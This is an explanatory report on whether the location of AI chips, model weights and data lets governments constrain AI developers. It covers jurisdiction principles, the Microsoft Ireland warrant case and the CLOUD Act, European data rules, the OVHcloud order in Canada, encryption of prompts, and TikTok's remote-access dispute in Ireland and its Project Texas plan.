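# Does the Location of Computers and Data Constrain AI Developers?

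## What has a location in AI, and who can give orders about it

An AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A company finds good values for the weights by running calculations over training data on thousands of specialised chips, then runs the finished model on more chips to answer users. The word "compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations they perform. The chips are in data centres, and every data centre is in some country, so governments have based much of their policy on location. Some require companies to keep data within the country, some pay for national clouds, and the United States restricts where sellers may ship advanced chips. These policies rest on the assumption that whoever hosts the machines has power over those who use them.

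The argument is older than AI. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, recall that early internet enthusiasts thought states could not control the network. States later gained control over a fair amount of it. China's filtering system and its rules for service providers drove out Google and Yahoo, and other countries borrowed from both Chinese and European digital rules, for instance by requiring companies to store data locally. But an AI system is harder to locate than a website's user records, because its parts can be in several countries at once.

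### Which parts move

| Part | What it is | What moving it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors in racks inside a data centre | Freight, and another site with enough power and cooling |
| Training data | Text, images and other records that go into training | A network transfer, where the law allows one |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | A network transfer, which leaves the original in place |
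| Prompts and answers | What users send and what they get back | Nothing special: they cross the network at every use |
| Operator | The company that runs the data centre or rents out its computing power | A sale or a new contract |
| Developer's staff | The people who write the code and start and stop the jobs | Nothing, if they have remote access |
| Parent company | The owner, which can direct its subsidiaries and their systems | A sale, or incorporation in another country |

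Remote access here means using a computer, or reading its data, over a network from another place. It allows an AI system to be hosted in more than one country. Suppose a Californian developer (the company that trains the model) rents chips in Malaysia from an operator whose parent company is in Singapore. Engineers in London start the training run, and a year later people in Brazil use the model through a data centre in Texas.

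Training and use can also happen in different places, and they need different machines. Training a leading model takes a great many chips working on one job. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train. Use, which engineers call inference, consists of separate requests that older chips can often handle.

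In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins tried to map which countries have the chips to train AI models and which can only run them. In October 2023 they went through the listings of six large cloud companies and found 187 cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that a customer can choose by location, in 39 countries. Thirty of those countries had at least one of the AI chips on the researchers' list. Seventeen had types suited to training, and thirteen had only the V100, a 2017 chip that is slow for training but adequate for running models. So a fair number of states might decide which models run on their soil, but fewer host the machines on which developers train them.

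The count is rough because it records which chip types a region offered, not how many chips it had, and leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú (2025) later covered nine companies in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had training hardware, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Some of the increase over the earlier count may come from the three extra companies.

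The data centre is the hardest part to move. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build and costs $32 billion, including its computers. xAI reportedly finished a smaller site, Colossus 1, in 122 days. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch's public database.

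Electricity largely determines where AI data centres go. Epoch expected those in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. A rack holding 72 Nvidia chips is a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, so it also needs liquid cooling. A lorry can move a rack, but finding another building that can power and cool thousands of them takes longer. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) therefore objects to theories of sovereignty that treat infrastructure as unlimited and interchangeable.

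Weights are another matter. The time to copy them over a network is

**transfer time = size in bits ÷ link speed in bits per second**

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers) at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10 billion bits each second, so the copy takes 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. The formula assumes that the link runs at full speed throughout, which real links seldom do. At a tenth of the speed the job still takes only four and a half hours. (A two-terabyte drive also fits in a coat pocket.)

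A real model gives a similar figure. *Kimi K3*, the data sheet for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about half a byte each. When Moonshot put the weights online in July 2026, Willison (2026) gave their size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. Anyone may download them, so confining the model to one country is no longer possible. But running it requires suitable machines, so a government that rations chips still has some power over people who already have the weights.

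By the same formula, 100 terabytes of training data would take about 22 hours to transfer over the faster link. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs to American data centres without losing much performance. The obstacles they mentioned were legal or political, such as European data that could not leave Europe.

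Distance hardly affects how quickly a text model can answer a user. In Epoch AI's example, a signal from a model in Texas travels at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second and reaches New York in 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about 50, while the model needs around ten seconds to produce a thousand words. Epoch says distance matters more for self-driving cars and some games, and Lehdonvirta's interviewees also gave it more weight, citing voice assistants. A company that hosts an ordinary chatbot close to its users probably does so for some reason other than speed.

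### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make law for people, things or events and to apply it. States claim it on several grounds, of which two matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state regulates what happens in its territory, and often conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects in its territory. The host state, the country where the data centre stands, relies on this principle. Under the nationality principle, a state regulates its nationals, including companies, wherever they act. The home state, the country where a company is headquartered or incorporated, can therefore claim jurisdiction over that company.

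Countries can interpret both the territorial and nationality principles broadly. In *International jurisdiction law*, Ryngaert cites a 2013 foreign-bribery case in which a US court held that emails passing through a US server were a sufficient link to American territory. He considers such links problematic because people cannot foresee which country's law a passing connection will trigger. US sanctions rules extend the nationality principle to foreign subsidiaries under American control, so incorporating a local company does not necessarily take a business outside American law. Other governments have protested, as the European Community did in 1982 over export rules, but the United States has kept the practice.

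International law does not rank these grounds, so several states can validly claim jurisdiction over the same building. Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon Web Services and the Chinese company Alibaba. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) points out that this exposes infrastructure in Malaysia to American and Chinese law as well as Malaysian law. If the servers hold records about people in Germany, German authorities may also have a claim.

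States may legislate for conduct abroad, within limits, but they may not send officers to enforce those laws in another state without its consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the 1927 *Lotus* case, between France and Turkey, that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Ryngaert counts arrests, the seizure of evidence and the inspection of facilities as enforcement. Only the host state can do these things at a data centre on its own authority.

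A home state has to work through the company. It can threaten the parent with fines, or its managers with prosecution, until they log in and do what the government wants done abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 uses this approach for stored data. Ryngaert regards the legality of such orders under international law as unsettled, but notes that Western states increasingly issue them. Whether the orders work depends partly on the parent's technical access, since a company without a working login or the encryption keys has little to hand over.

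*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, makes the same distinction between claiming jurisdiction and having control. It says that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

### Three powers

"Control" is still too vague to test. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* borrows a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that whoever holds the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and can cut users off. Regulation adds a third possibility, which is to let the activity go on, but on terms. That gives three powers to look for in any dispute over AI infrastructure:

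- Obtaining data. This covers prompts, training data, usage records and the weights themselves. A host state can carry off the disks, which may be unreadable if the keys are abroad. A home state can order the company to retrieve the data.
- Stopping an activity. A host state can cut the power or close the building. That is certain to work on the spot, but it also hits every other customer inside, and a developer with a copy of the weights and spare chips elsewhere can start again. A home state can order the company to end a service in every country at once.
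- Setting conditions. A government may demand an audit before training begins, or records of who rents the chips. For this it needs a way of checking compliance over months or years, and something valuable to withhold from a company that refuses.

Someone can hold one of these without the others. A host, for example, may be able to switch off a model without knowing what people are using it for.

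Data residency differs from sovereignty in the same way. Data residency is a requirement or promise that data stay in a named country or region. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure and its use. A company can fully meet a promise to keep data in Germany by storing it on a server in Frankfurt, even if its staff run that server from another continent.

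### Does hosting give leverage?

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that location does constrain AI developers. Compute is physical and has to be housed somewhere, which puts it under territorial jurisdiction. They call this "the most enforceable form of jurisdiction", and small states have it as well as large ones. Officials can inspect a data centre, disconnect it or seize what is inside. They can also find the biggest sites, whose cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, according to Epoch AI. The owner of a $32 billion site cannot move it when the rules change. A state that hosts training hardware could therefore insist on checks before a model is trained there, even if it has no AI companies of its own and its market is too small to matter to developers. A state that legislates for machines abroad depends on another government not objecting.

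The opposing view is that ownership and networks leave the host country with a largely nominal role. The operator's engineers may work abroad and take instructions from a parent company that answers to a different government. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that a government may believe its system is sovereign while critical actions still depend on a vendor's keys or on data centres in other countries. Companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models to governments, but critics cited in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) think such products hide a continuing dependence on American firms. Hosting a data centre also doesn't change where its chips come from. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú treat territory, the nationality of the data centre's owner and the nationality of the chip vendor as separate levels of compute sovereignty.

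The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Lehdonvirta and colleagues concede that a cloud company's nationality matters, and Richardson and colleagues accept that a claim through the operator may fail. Neither group's main evidence settles it. A map of chips shows where a host government could act, and a list of operators shows which home governments could try to, but neither shows what happened when a government gave an order. The informative cases are those in which the host and the company's home government want different things. If possession of the machines matters most, the host should prevail over the parent company's objections, at least when it is prepared to close the site. If ownership and remote access matter more, the parent company and its home government should prevail, and moving the servers should change little.

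## Court orders for data stored in another country

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. The emails were on a server in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to retrieve them, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The courts had to decide whether the warrant's reach depended on where the emails were stored (Ireland, the host state) or where the company was based (the United States, its home state).

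Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin because it assigned accounts to data centres according to the country users gave when they signed up. It did this because nearby servers respond faster, and it did not check what users had entered. Its employees in the United States could still retrieve the emails from their desks.

The magistrate ruled against Microsoft in 2014, reasoning that a warrant served on a provider worked much like a subpoena, which obliges the recipient to produce documents it controls, wherever they are. A district judge agreed, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed in July 2016. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has indicated otherwise, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the basis for the warrant, did not mention servers abroad. The judges therefore asked where the relevant conduct would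 take place. The government said it would take place in the United States, where Microsoft would disclose the emails. But the judges thought the warrant rules existed mainly to protect users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would collect the messages on the government's behalf.

Investigators could still ask Ireland for the evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and Irish authorities would then obtain it under Irish law. Ireland had told the court that it would consider such a request quickly.

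In January 2017 the appeals court split four to four on whether to rehear the case, and judges elsewhere declined to follow its ruling. One of them, in Philadelphia, heard a case involving Google, whose software automatically broke files into pieces and moved them between countries. The data could move to another country between the day the police applied for a warrant and the day they served it, so a rule based on the server's location was of little use.

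The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. Before it ruled, Congress attached the CLOUD Act to a spending bill, which became law on 23 March. The government then obtained a new warrant under the act, which left the two sides with nothing to dispute. On 17 April the Court ordered the case dismissed as moot, without deciding whether the 1986 law applied to data stored in Dublin.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

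The Act's central rule is that a provider must preserve or disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

The rule applies to providers that let users send or receive electronic communications, such as email companies, and to providers that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Cloud companies clearly fall into the second group, and companies that host chatbots probably do too, since customers send them text to process. A laboratory that trains models on its own machines and sells nothing to the public falls outside both groups, though prosecutors could still serve it with an ordinary subpoena or search its offices.

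Neither definition requires American ownership. A provider only has to be within the jurisdiction of American courts, and a foreign company can meet that condition by doing enough business in the United States. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, the French senator Olivia Richard (2025) counts both foreign subsidiaries of American groups and non-American companies with American customers among the companies exposed. The second group is probably smaller than that wording suggests, because a court would first examine the company's ties to the United States, and a few customers might not be enough.

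The Act does not define "control". In civil disputes, American courts usually ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the documents, and some ask only whether it can get them in practice. Wherever the data centre is, a parent company that can give instructions to its Irish subsidiary would normally meet either test, while a subsidiary ordered to produce its parent's files has a better argument that it does not control them.

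What investigators need depends on the type of data:

| Type of data | Examples from an AI service | Usual order | What investigators must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Prompts, answers, uploaded files | Search warrant from a judge | Probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime |
| Other customer records | Detailed activity logs | Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
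| Basic subscriber details | Name, payment method, IP addresses, session times | Subpoena, with no judge's prior approval | Relevance to the investigation |

As written, the 1986 law still lets prosecutors obtain some stored content with less than a warrant, but they largely stopped trying after a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution protects the privacy of stored email.

The Act also gives providers a narrow way to object to an order for content. A provider has 14 days from receiving the order to ask the court to cancel or change it. The customer must be neither a "US person" (a term that includes citizens and permanent residents) nor living in the United States, and disclosure must create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has an executive agreement under the Act. The judge can grant the request only after finding that disclosure would break that law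 and that the interests of justice favour the objection. Executive agreements also let the partner country's police send certain orders directly to American providers. The first two, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. The European Union and the United States opened talks in 2019 but had not concluded an agreement by 2025.

A provider with French or German data has to fall back on comity, an older doctrine that lets a judge weigh another country's interests before enforcing an order. The Act left comity intact, but the judge has discretion, so the provider has no right to win.

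### The European rules on the other side

EU law can restrict compliance with the same order. As Richard explains, under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a demand for personal data from a court or agency outside the EU can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data, so disclosure without a treaty can still be legal. A company that wrongly relies on one of those grounds risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

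Article 32 of the EU Data Act, in force since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data where that access would conflict with European law. Non-personal data includes factory records and arguably a model's weights. Where no treaty applies, a provider may still comply with a foreign order if that country's legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate. A court there must also be able to hear objections and take European legal interests into account. Some American warrants might meet these conditions.

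The two articles put the company at legal risk in Europe if it obeys a US court order, but they do not bind a judge in New York, so the company is still at risk in the United States if it refuses. A large provider with customers and buildings on both continents cannot avoid this conflict by choosing a different data centre.

The EU has adopted a rule much like the American one. Its e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, allows authorities in a member state to order a provider that serves customers in the Union to produce electronic evidence, wherever the data are stored. Microsoft's French managers raised this in their defence, with some justification, since European governments object to the reach of the CLOUD Act but want the same reach for their own investigators.

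### Intelligence collection under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a separate power, although arguments about the CLOUD Act often confuse the two. It allows American intelligence agencies to compel American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The agencies do not have to suspect a crime. A special court reviews the programme's general rules each year, but no judge approves the individual targets. Richard notes that the power covers servers abroad if the cloud company is domiciled in the United States.

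American intelligence collection is the more serious risk for a European government worried about espionage. The EU's Court of Justice cited this collection, rather than criminal warrants, when it struck down the legal arrangement for transatlantic data transfers in 2020. It found that the collection was disproportionate and that the people affected had too little recourse in the courts. A replacement arrangement survived a first challenge in September 2025.

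### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025, the date set by its chairman (Uzenat, *Convocation*, 2025), a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives under oath. The senators asked for a guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French authorities' consent. Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs in France, replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to the Senate's summary, *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*.

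Carniaux added that the situation had never arisen. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he said that Microsoft examined every American request closely and could refuse those that were formally unfounded, but had to comply with the rest. He said it would also need permission from the American authorities before warning the customer. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

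The law had not changed, but the testimony mattered because a company that advertised European storage had conceded on the record that storing data in France could not protect it from a valid American order.

A second inquiry, this time in the lower house, questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon on 13 May 2026. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether a provider would have to hand over French data once an American judge had confirmed the order and every appeal had failed. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, answered that Microsoft contested such requests in court and had never disclosed data from a European public administration. For private companies, she said, there had been one case in three years. The Assemblée nationale's minutes, *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), show that Chatelain repeated the question without getting a yes or a no. Only Google's representative said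 plainly that his company complied with judges' orders, whether the judge was German, Canadian, Chilean, American or French.

### How often American orders succeed

Defenders of the CLOUD Act say it is much narrower than its reputation suggests. De Bilbao stressed that it allows no bulk access. Investigators must name what they want and persuade a judge that the data are likely to contain evidence of a crime. Since 2017, the Justice Department has also advised prosecutors to seek data directly from a business customer where they can, rather than from its cloud provider.

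The Act limits foreign governments to serious crime when they use an executive agreement, but American prosecutors can seek a warrant for lesser offences too. Her defence was therefore too generous in describing the Act as concerning serious crimes, such as terrorism and child abuse.

The published figures mostly support the claim that disclosures of business content are rare. Chatelain (2026) reviewed the companies' transparency reports in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*. Amazon reports no disclosure to the US government of content belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Microsoft reported three American warrants that led it to disclose business content stored abroad, and one of the companies affected was European. For the first half of 2025, it had reported disclosures concerning five non-American companies. One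 of those was also European, and Microsoft described it as a US government contractor.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with de Bilbao's figure of one case in three years. She may have been thinking only of European customers, but the two reports would still add up to two cases unless they counted the same one. She did say she was not a specialist and offered to send details in writing.

Three companies, or five, is very few for a provider of Microsoft's size. But Chatelain points out that the count covers only businesses' content, which leaves out metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, and all data belonging to private individuals. The count also gives almost no information about national security requests, which American companies may publish only in broad ranges.

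In the first half of 2025, Google received between 0 and 499 FISA requests for content worldwide, covering at least 177,500 accounts. Microsoft also received between 0 and 499, covering at least 33,500 accounts. Amazon reported between 0 and 249 national security requests of all kinds. The companies do not publish how many of the accounts belonged to Europeans or where the data was stored, so outsiders cannot compare these totals directly with Microsoft's handful of warrants. Still, the totals suggest that the US government is more likely to obtain the data of someone in France who uses an American service through section 702 than through the CLOUD Act.

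Ordinary domestic requests are far more common than the disclosures that worry French politicians. Google's representative told the deputies that the company receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80% of them. The rest fail because the content is gone, the account is closed or the request is badly worded. French investigators can therefore usually get data from an American company without physical access to its servers.

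### OVHcloud and the French blocking statute

European providers can face this problem too. OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, is based in Roubaix, France. On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered it to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police, subscriber information and metadata linked to four IP addresses. The order did not cover the content of communications. The data were on servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*.

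The order named the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary, Hebergement OVH Inc. The subsidiary replied that it had no technical access to the parent's customer records. The parent said it had no physical presence in Canada and that French law prohibited it from complying.

The prohibition comes from a 1968 law known as the blocking statute. One article forbids people to give foreign authorities information that touches on France's security, sovereignty or essential economic interests. Another requires foreign investigators to seek evidence through treaty channels. Offenders face six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. The economy ministry explained these penalties in its reply to *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, in which the deputy Bastien Lachaud asked what the government would do for OVHcloud.

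France's economic security service wrote in May 2024 and again in January 2025 that direct disclosure would be illegal. In February 2025 the justice ministry offered to process a treaty request faster than usual. OVHcloud had already preserved the data and was ready to release them in response to such a request. France was therefore willing to help with the investigation, and the dispute was only about whose order the company would obey.

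On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty* (2025), a critical commentary by a Canadian lawyer who handles such orders for companies, sets out her reasoning:

- The Canadian subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had helped the police with foreign IP addresses before.
- The parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, since OVHcloud ran data centres there and presented itself on its website as one global business.
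- The French statute applied, but France had rarely enforced it, so the risk of prosecution was minimal.
- The treaty procedure was optional, and the police could choose the faster route.
- Canada's national security interest outweighed respect for the French rules.

In the commentary, the lawyer disputes nearly every step of the court's reasoning. The "virtual presence" test comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about Craigslist, which had already said it would comply with a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud refused from the start. A subsidiary does not control its parent's records just because it passes on a request as a favour. The lawyer also thinks it is dangerous for a judge to discount an ally's law because prosecutors seldom use it. If Canadian courts do that, a French or Chinese court could order a company in Toronto to break Canadian law, and Canada would have little ground to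 object.

The objection about control seems strong, especially because the subsidiary could not open the files. The finding on the French statute has more precedent behind it. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that an American court could order a French company to produce evidence despite the same statute.

OVHcloud had until 27 October 2025 to hand over the data. At the end of that month, it asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the decision and suspend the order in the meantime. The French ministry answered Lachaud in March 2026 but declined to discuss the case, which it described as still in progress.

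Whatever the higher court decides, the dispute shows that a European provider can become exposed to foreign court orders by operating abroad. Canada's leverage was the threat of contempt proceedings in Ontario, which was serious because the group has customers, staff and buildings in Canada. A French company with no business outside Europe would have much less to lose by ignoring the order. The location that mattered here was that of the company's other assets, not the data. Several European governments now want "sovereign" clouds under European ownership, but a provider of that kind would take on the same risk each time it opened a branch abroad.

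### Encryption and readable prompts

Encryption would let a provider avoid the question of which court to obey. It scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. If only the customer holds the key, a provider that receives a warrant can deliver only scrambled data, and investigators have to approach the customer. De Bilbao told the deputies that Microsoft could not supply data when the keys were in the customer's own vault. Google lets business customers keep their keys with an outside partner such as the French defence company Thales.

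This works well for backups and archives, which may sit untouched for years. It does not normally hide who logged in, when, and from which address, the kind of information the RCMP wanted from OVHcloud.

Encryption also works less well once the provider has to process the data. Vincent Strubel, the head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told Chatelain's inquiry that processing encrypted data requires the key to be in the cloud with the data, where the provider can access it. This problem arises with every request to an AI service. Before a language model can answer a prompt, software on the server converts the text into a series of numbers, and anyone who can read the server's memory can convert them back. The model's answer is just as readable. A cloud company can therefore store a customer's documents without being able to read them, but it cannot use an ordinary hosted model to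 summarise them without having access to their contents.

The provider could delete the prompt and the answer immediately, and would then have no stored data to hand over under a later order. Many services keep them, however, so that users can return to old conversations or staff can investigate misuse. A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, handling copyright suits by news publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September.

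Confidential computing tries to close the gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, and its hardware is meant to keep out the rest of the machine, including the operator's own administrators. A typical request goes as follows:

1. The protected area starts up, and the chip produces a signed record of the software running in it.
2. The customer's computer checks that record against the software it expects.
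3. If they match, the customer's computer sends the key, which only the protected area can use.
4. The software decrypts the prompt there, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Microsoft has offered the technique in its Azure cloud since 2017, and Nvidia's H100 chips support it for AI workloads. Amazon says that Nitro, a security system built into its servers, also prevents any Amazon operator from reading customer data. If such systems work as described, an order to the cloud company would yield only encrypted data.

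ANSSI's Strubel said that confidential computing was not reliable or widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the provider. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and must know what the approved software does, because a program that runs in a protected area can still write every prompt to an ordinary log, where it is unprotected.

Chatelain repeats a trade journalist's claim that American courts can order a company to hand over technical components or modify its systems to allow access, but the precedents are mixed. In 2013 a federal court made Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, surrender encryption keys that it held itself, and the owner shut the service down. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then withdrew when it found another way in, so no appeals court settled the question. The CLOUD Act itself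 does not require providers to decrypt data. If a provider has never held the keys, their absence is therefore a real obstacle to an ordinary warrant, but a determined government might still get the data.

### Evidence without control over training

These orders let a government obtain records, but not control what a developer does next. A prosecutor with a CLOUD Act warrant cannot halt a training run, choose the training data or impose a safety test. If a cloud company held a developer's unencrypted weights and a judge found probable cause, the government might in principle use a warrant to obtain a copy. That would be a serious loss of secrecy, but it would not interrupt the developer's training.

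Cutting someone off from a service takes a different legal instrument from obtaining their data. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, for authorising arrest warrants against Israeli leaders. Google's representative confirmed to Chatelain's inquiry that Guillou could no longer open a Gmail account or use the company's office software, even for private use. An executive order forbade American companies and their foreign subsidiaries to serve him, and it required no warrant or request for his data.

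## TikTok and data read from abroad

ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, is also one of China's largest AI developers. It makes the chatbot Doubao, and TikTok depends on a machine-learning model that picks the next video for each user. ByteDance stored Western users' data outside China, but its staff in China could read it, which worried regulators in both Europe and the United States. Ireland tried to restrict this access, and the United States eventually forced a change of ownership.

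### Why viewing counted as a transfer

TikTok's main European establishment is in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead regulator under the GDPR. The commission opened an inquiry in September 2021. TikTok told it that the data of users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) were on servers in Singapore and the United States, and that staff of ByteDance companies in China accessed them only remotely.

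The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area but does not define a transfer. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2023 set three conditions. The sender must be subject to the GDPR, it must send the data or make them available to another organisation, and that organisation must be outside the area. The location of the server is not a condition. A Dublin company makes no transfer when its employee opens a file on her laptop during a business trip to Shanghai, because the data stay within the company, but it does make one when an engineer at a sister company in Beijing opens the file.

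A transfer is legal if the data remain protected. The European Commission has never recognised Chinese law as adequate, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to follow European standards. Those clauses cannot bind the Chinese state, so a company that uses them must check whether local law would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises, and stop the transfers if it would.

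In its assessment, TikTok accepted that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short of European standards. But it argued that Chinese authorities could lawfully demand only data stored in China. Microsoft had made a similar argument about American warrants and its server in Dublin. The Data Protection Commission (2025) replied that remote access meant that computers in China processed the data, and that TikTok had not properly assessed how Chinese law applied to that processing.

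The regulator did not find that the Chinese authorities had obtained anyone's data. TikTok says it has never received a request from them for European user data, or given them any. The case depended on the burden of proof. Because TikTok had to show that the data were safe, the regulator only had to show that TikTok had not done so.

In its decision of 30 April 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that did not name China or mention remote access. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and to stop processing in China any European data that had arrived there through remote access. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), called the decision the first enforcement action on international transfers to concern remote access rather than storage.

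### The data that were in China after all

In April 2025, TikTok told the regulator that some European data had in fact been stored on servers in China. The regulator had already sent its draft decision to its European counterparts. TikTok blamed a technical issue found by its own monitoring and said it had since deleted the data, according to The Brussels Times' *TikTok*. The fine still concerned only remote access. On 4 July 2025, the regulator opened a second inquiry, this one into the storage, and announced it in *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025).

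For more than three years, a regulator with legal powers of investigation relied on a wrong account of where the data were, and it learned the truth from the company. Inspecting a data centre cannot fully verify a promise about where data are stored, although such promises are supposed to be easy to check because servers have physical locations. An inspector who finds the right files in Singapore still cannot tell whether someone has made another copy elsewhere.

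### The appeal

TikTok's appeal automatically postponed payment of the fines but not the other orders, so the company asked the High Court to suspend those too. It estimated its potential losses at $3 billion, according to The Irish Times's *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025). Compliance would have meant cutting off data access for thousands of employees in China, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. The regulator answered that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk, a figure given in Mulcahy's judgment in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025). The judge sided with TikTok in November 2025, finding that the risk to users was limited and temporary and that the harm to the company would be almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, RTÉ reported.

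In the main ruling, on 3 June 2026, the High Court upheld both findings against TikTok and rejected its argument that an exporter need only satisfy itself that data will be safe. A regulator may find the exporter's assessment inadequate without doing its own study of the foreign law. That makes the rule much easier to enforce, since European officials would otherwise have to prove what Chinese security agencies can do.

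The court nevertheless set aside the orders on transfers. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court did so because the regulator had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why Project Clover made no difference to the orders it chose.

TikTok launched Project Clover, its programme for protecting European data, in 2023 and said it would cost €12 billion over ten years. The programme includes data centres in Ireland and Norway, tighter limits on staff access, and monitoring by NCC Group, a British security company. It also uses pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes before staff see a record. The regulator's findings cover only transfers up to 17 May 2023, so they are weak evidence about how well Clover works now.

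The ruling left no suspension order in force. At the end of June, the regulator's chair, Des Hogan, said that the regulator would have to decide whether to impose new measures and that TikTok could appeal those too (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). Nearly five years after the inquiry began, the company could still let staff in China open European data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*).

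The fine is also unsettled. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Such delays are common. The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on all companies and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). So Ireland has established that remote access is a transfer but has not yet made TikTok change anything.

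### Project Texas

TikTok had already tried a similar approach in the United States. In June 2022 it said it was routing all American traffic to servers run by Oracle, an American cloud company. The same day, BuzzFeed News published leaked recordings of internal meetings in which employees said that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. In December, ByteDance admitted that staff had used TikTok data, including IP addresses, to try to find out which employees were talking to journalists.

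The company proposed Project Texas in a draft agreement that it gave the US government in August 2022. A new American subsidiary would look after sensitive user data, under directors acceptable to the government. Oracle would store the data and control how they could leave. It would also inspect the source code (the instructions that programmers write) and build the app from it. If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could shut the service down in the United States. TikTok later said it had spent more than $2 billion on carrying out parts of the plan.

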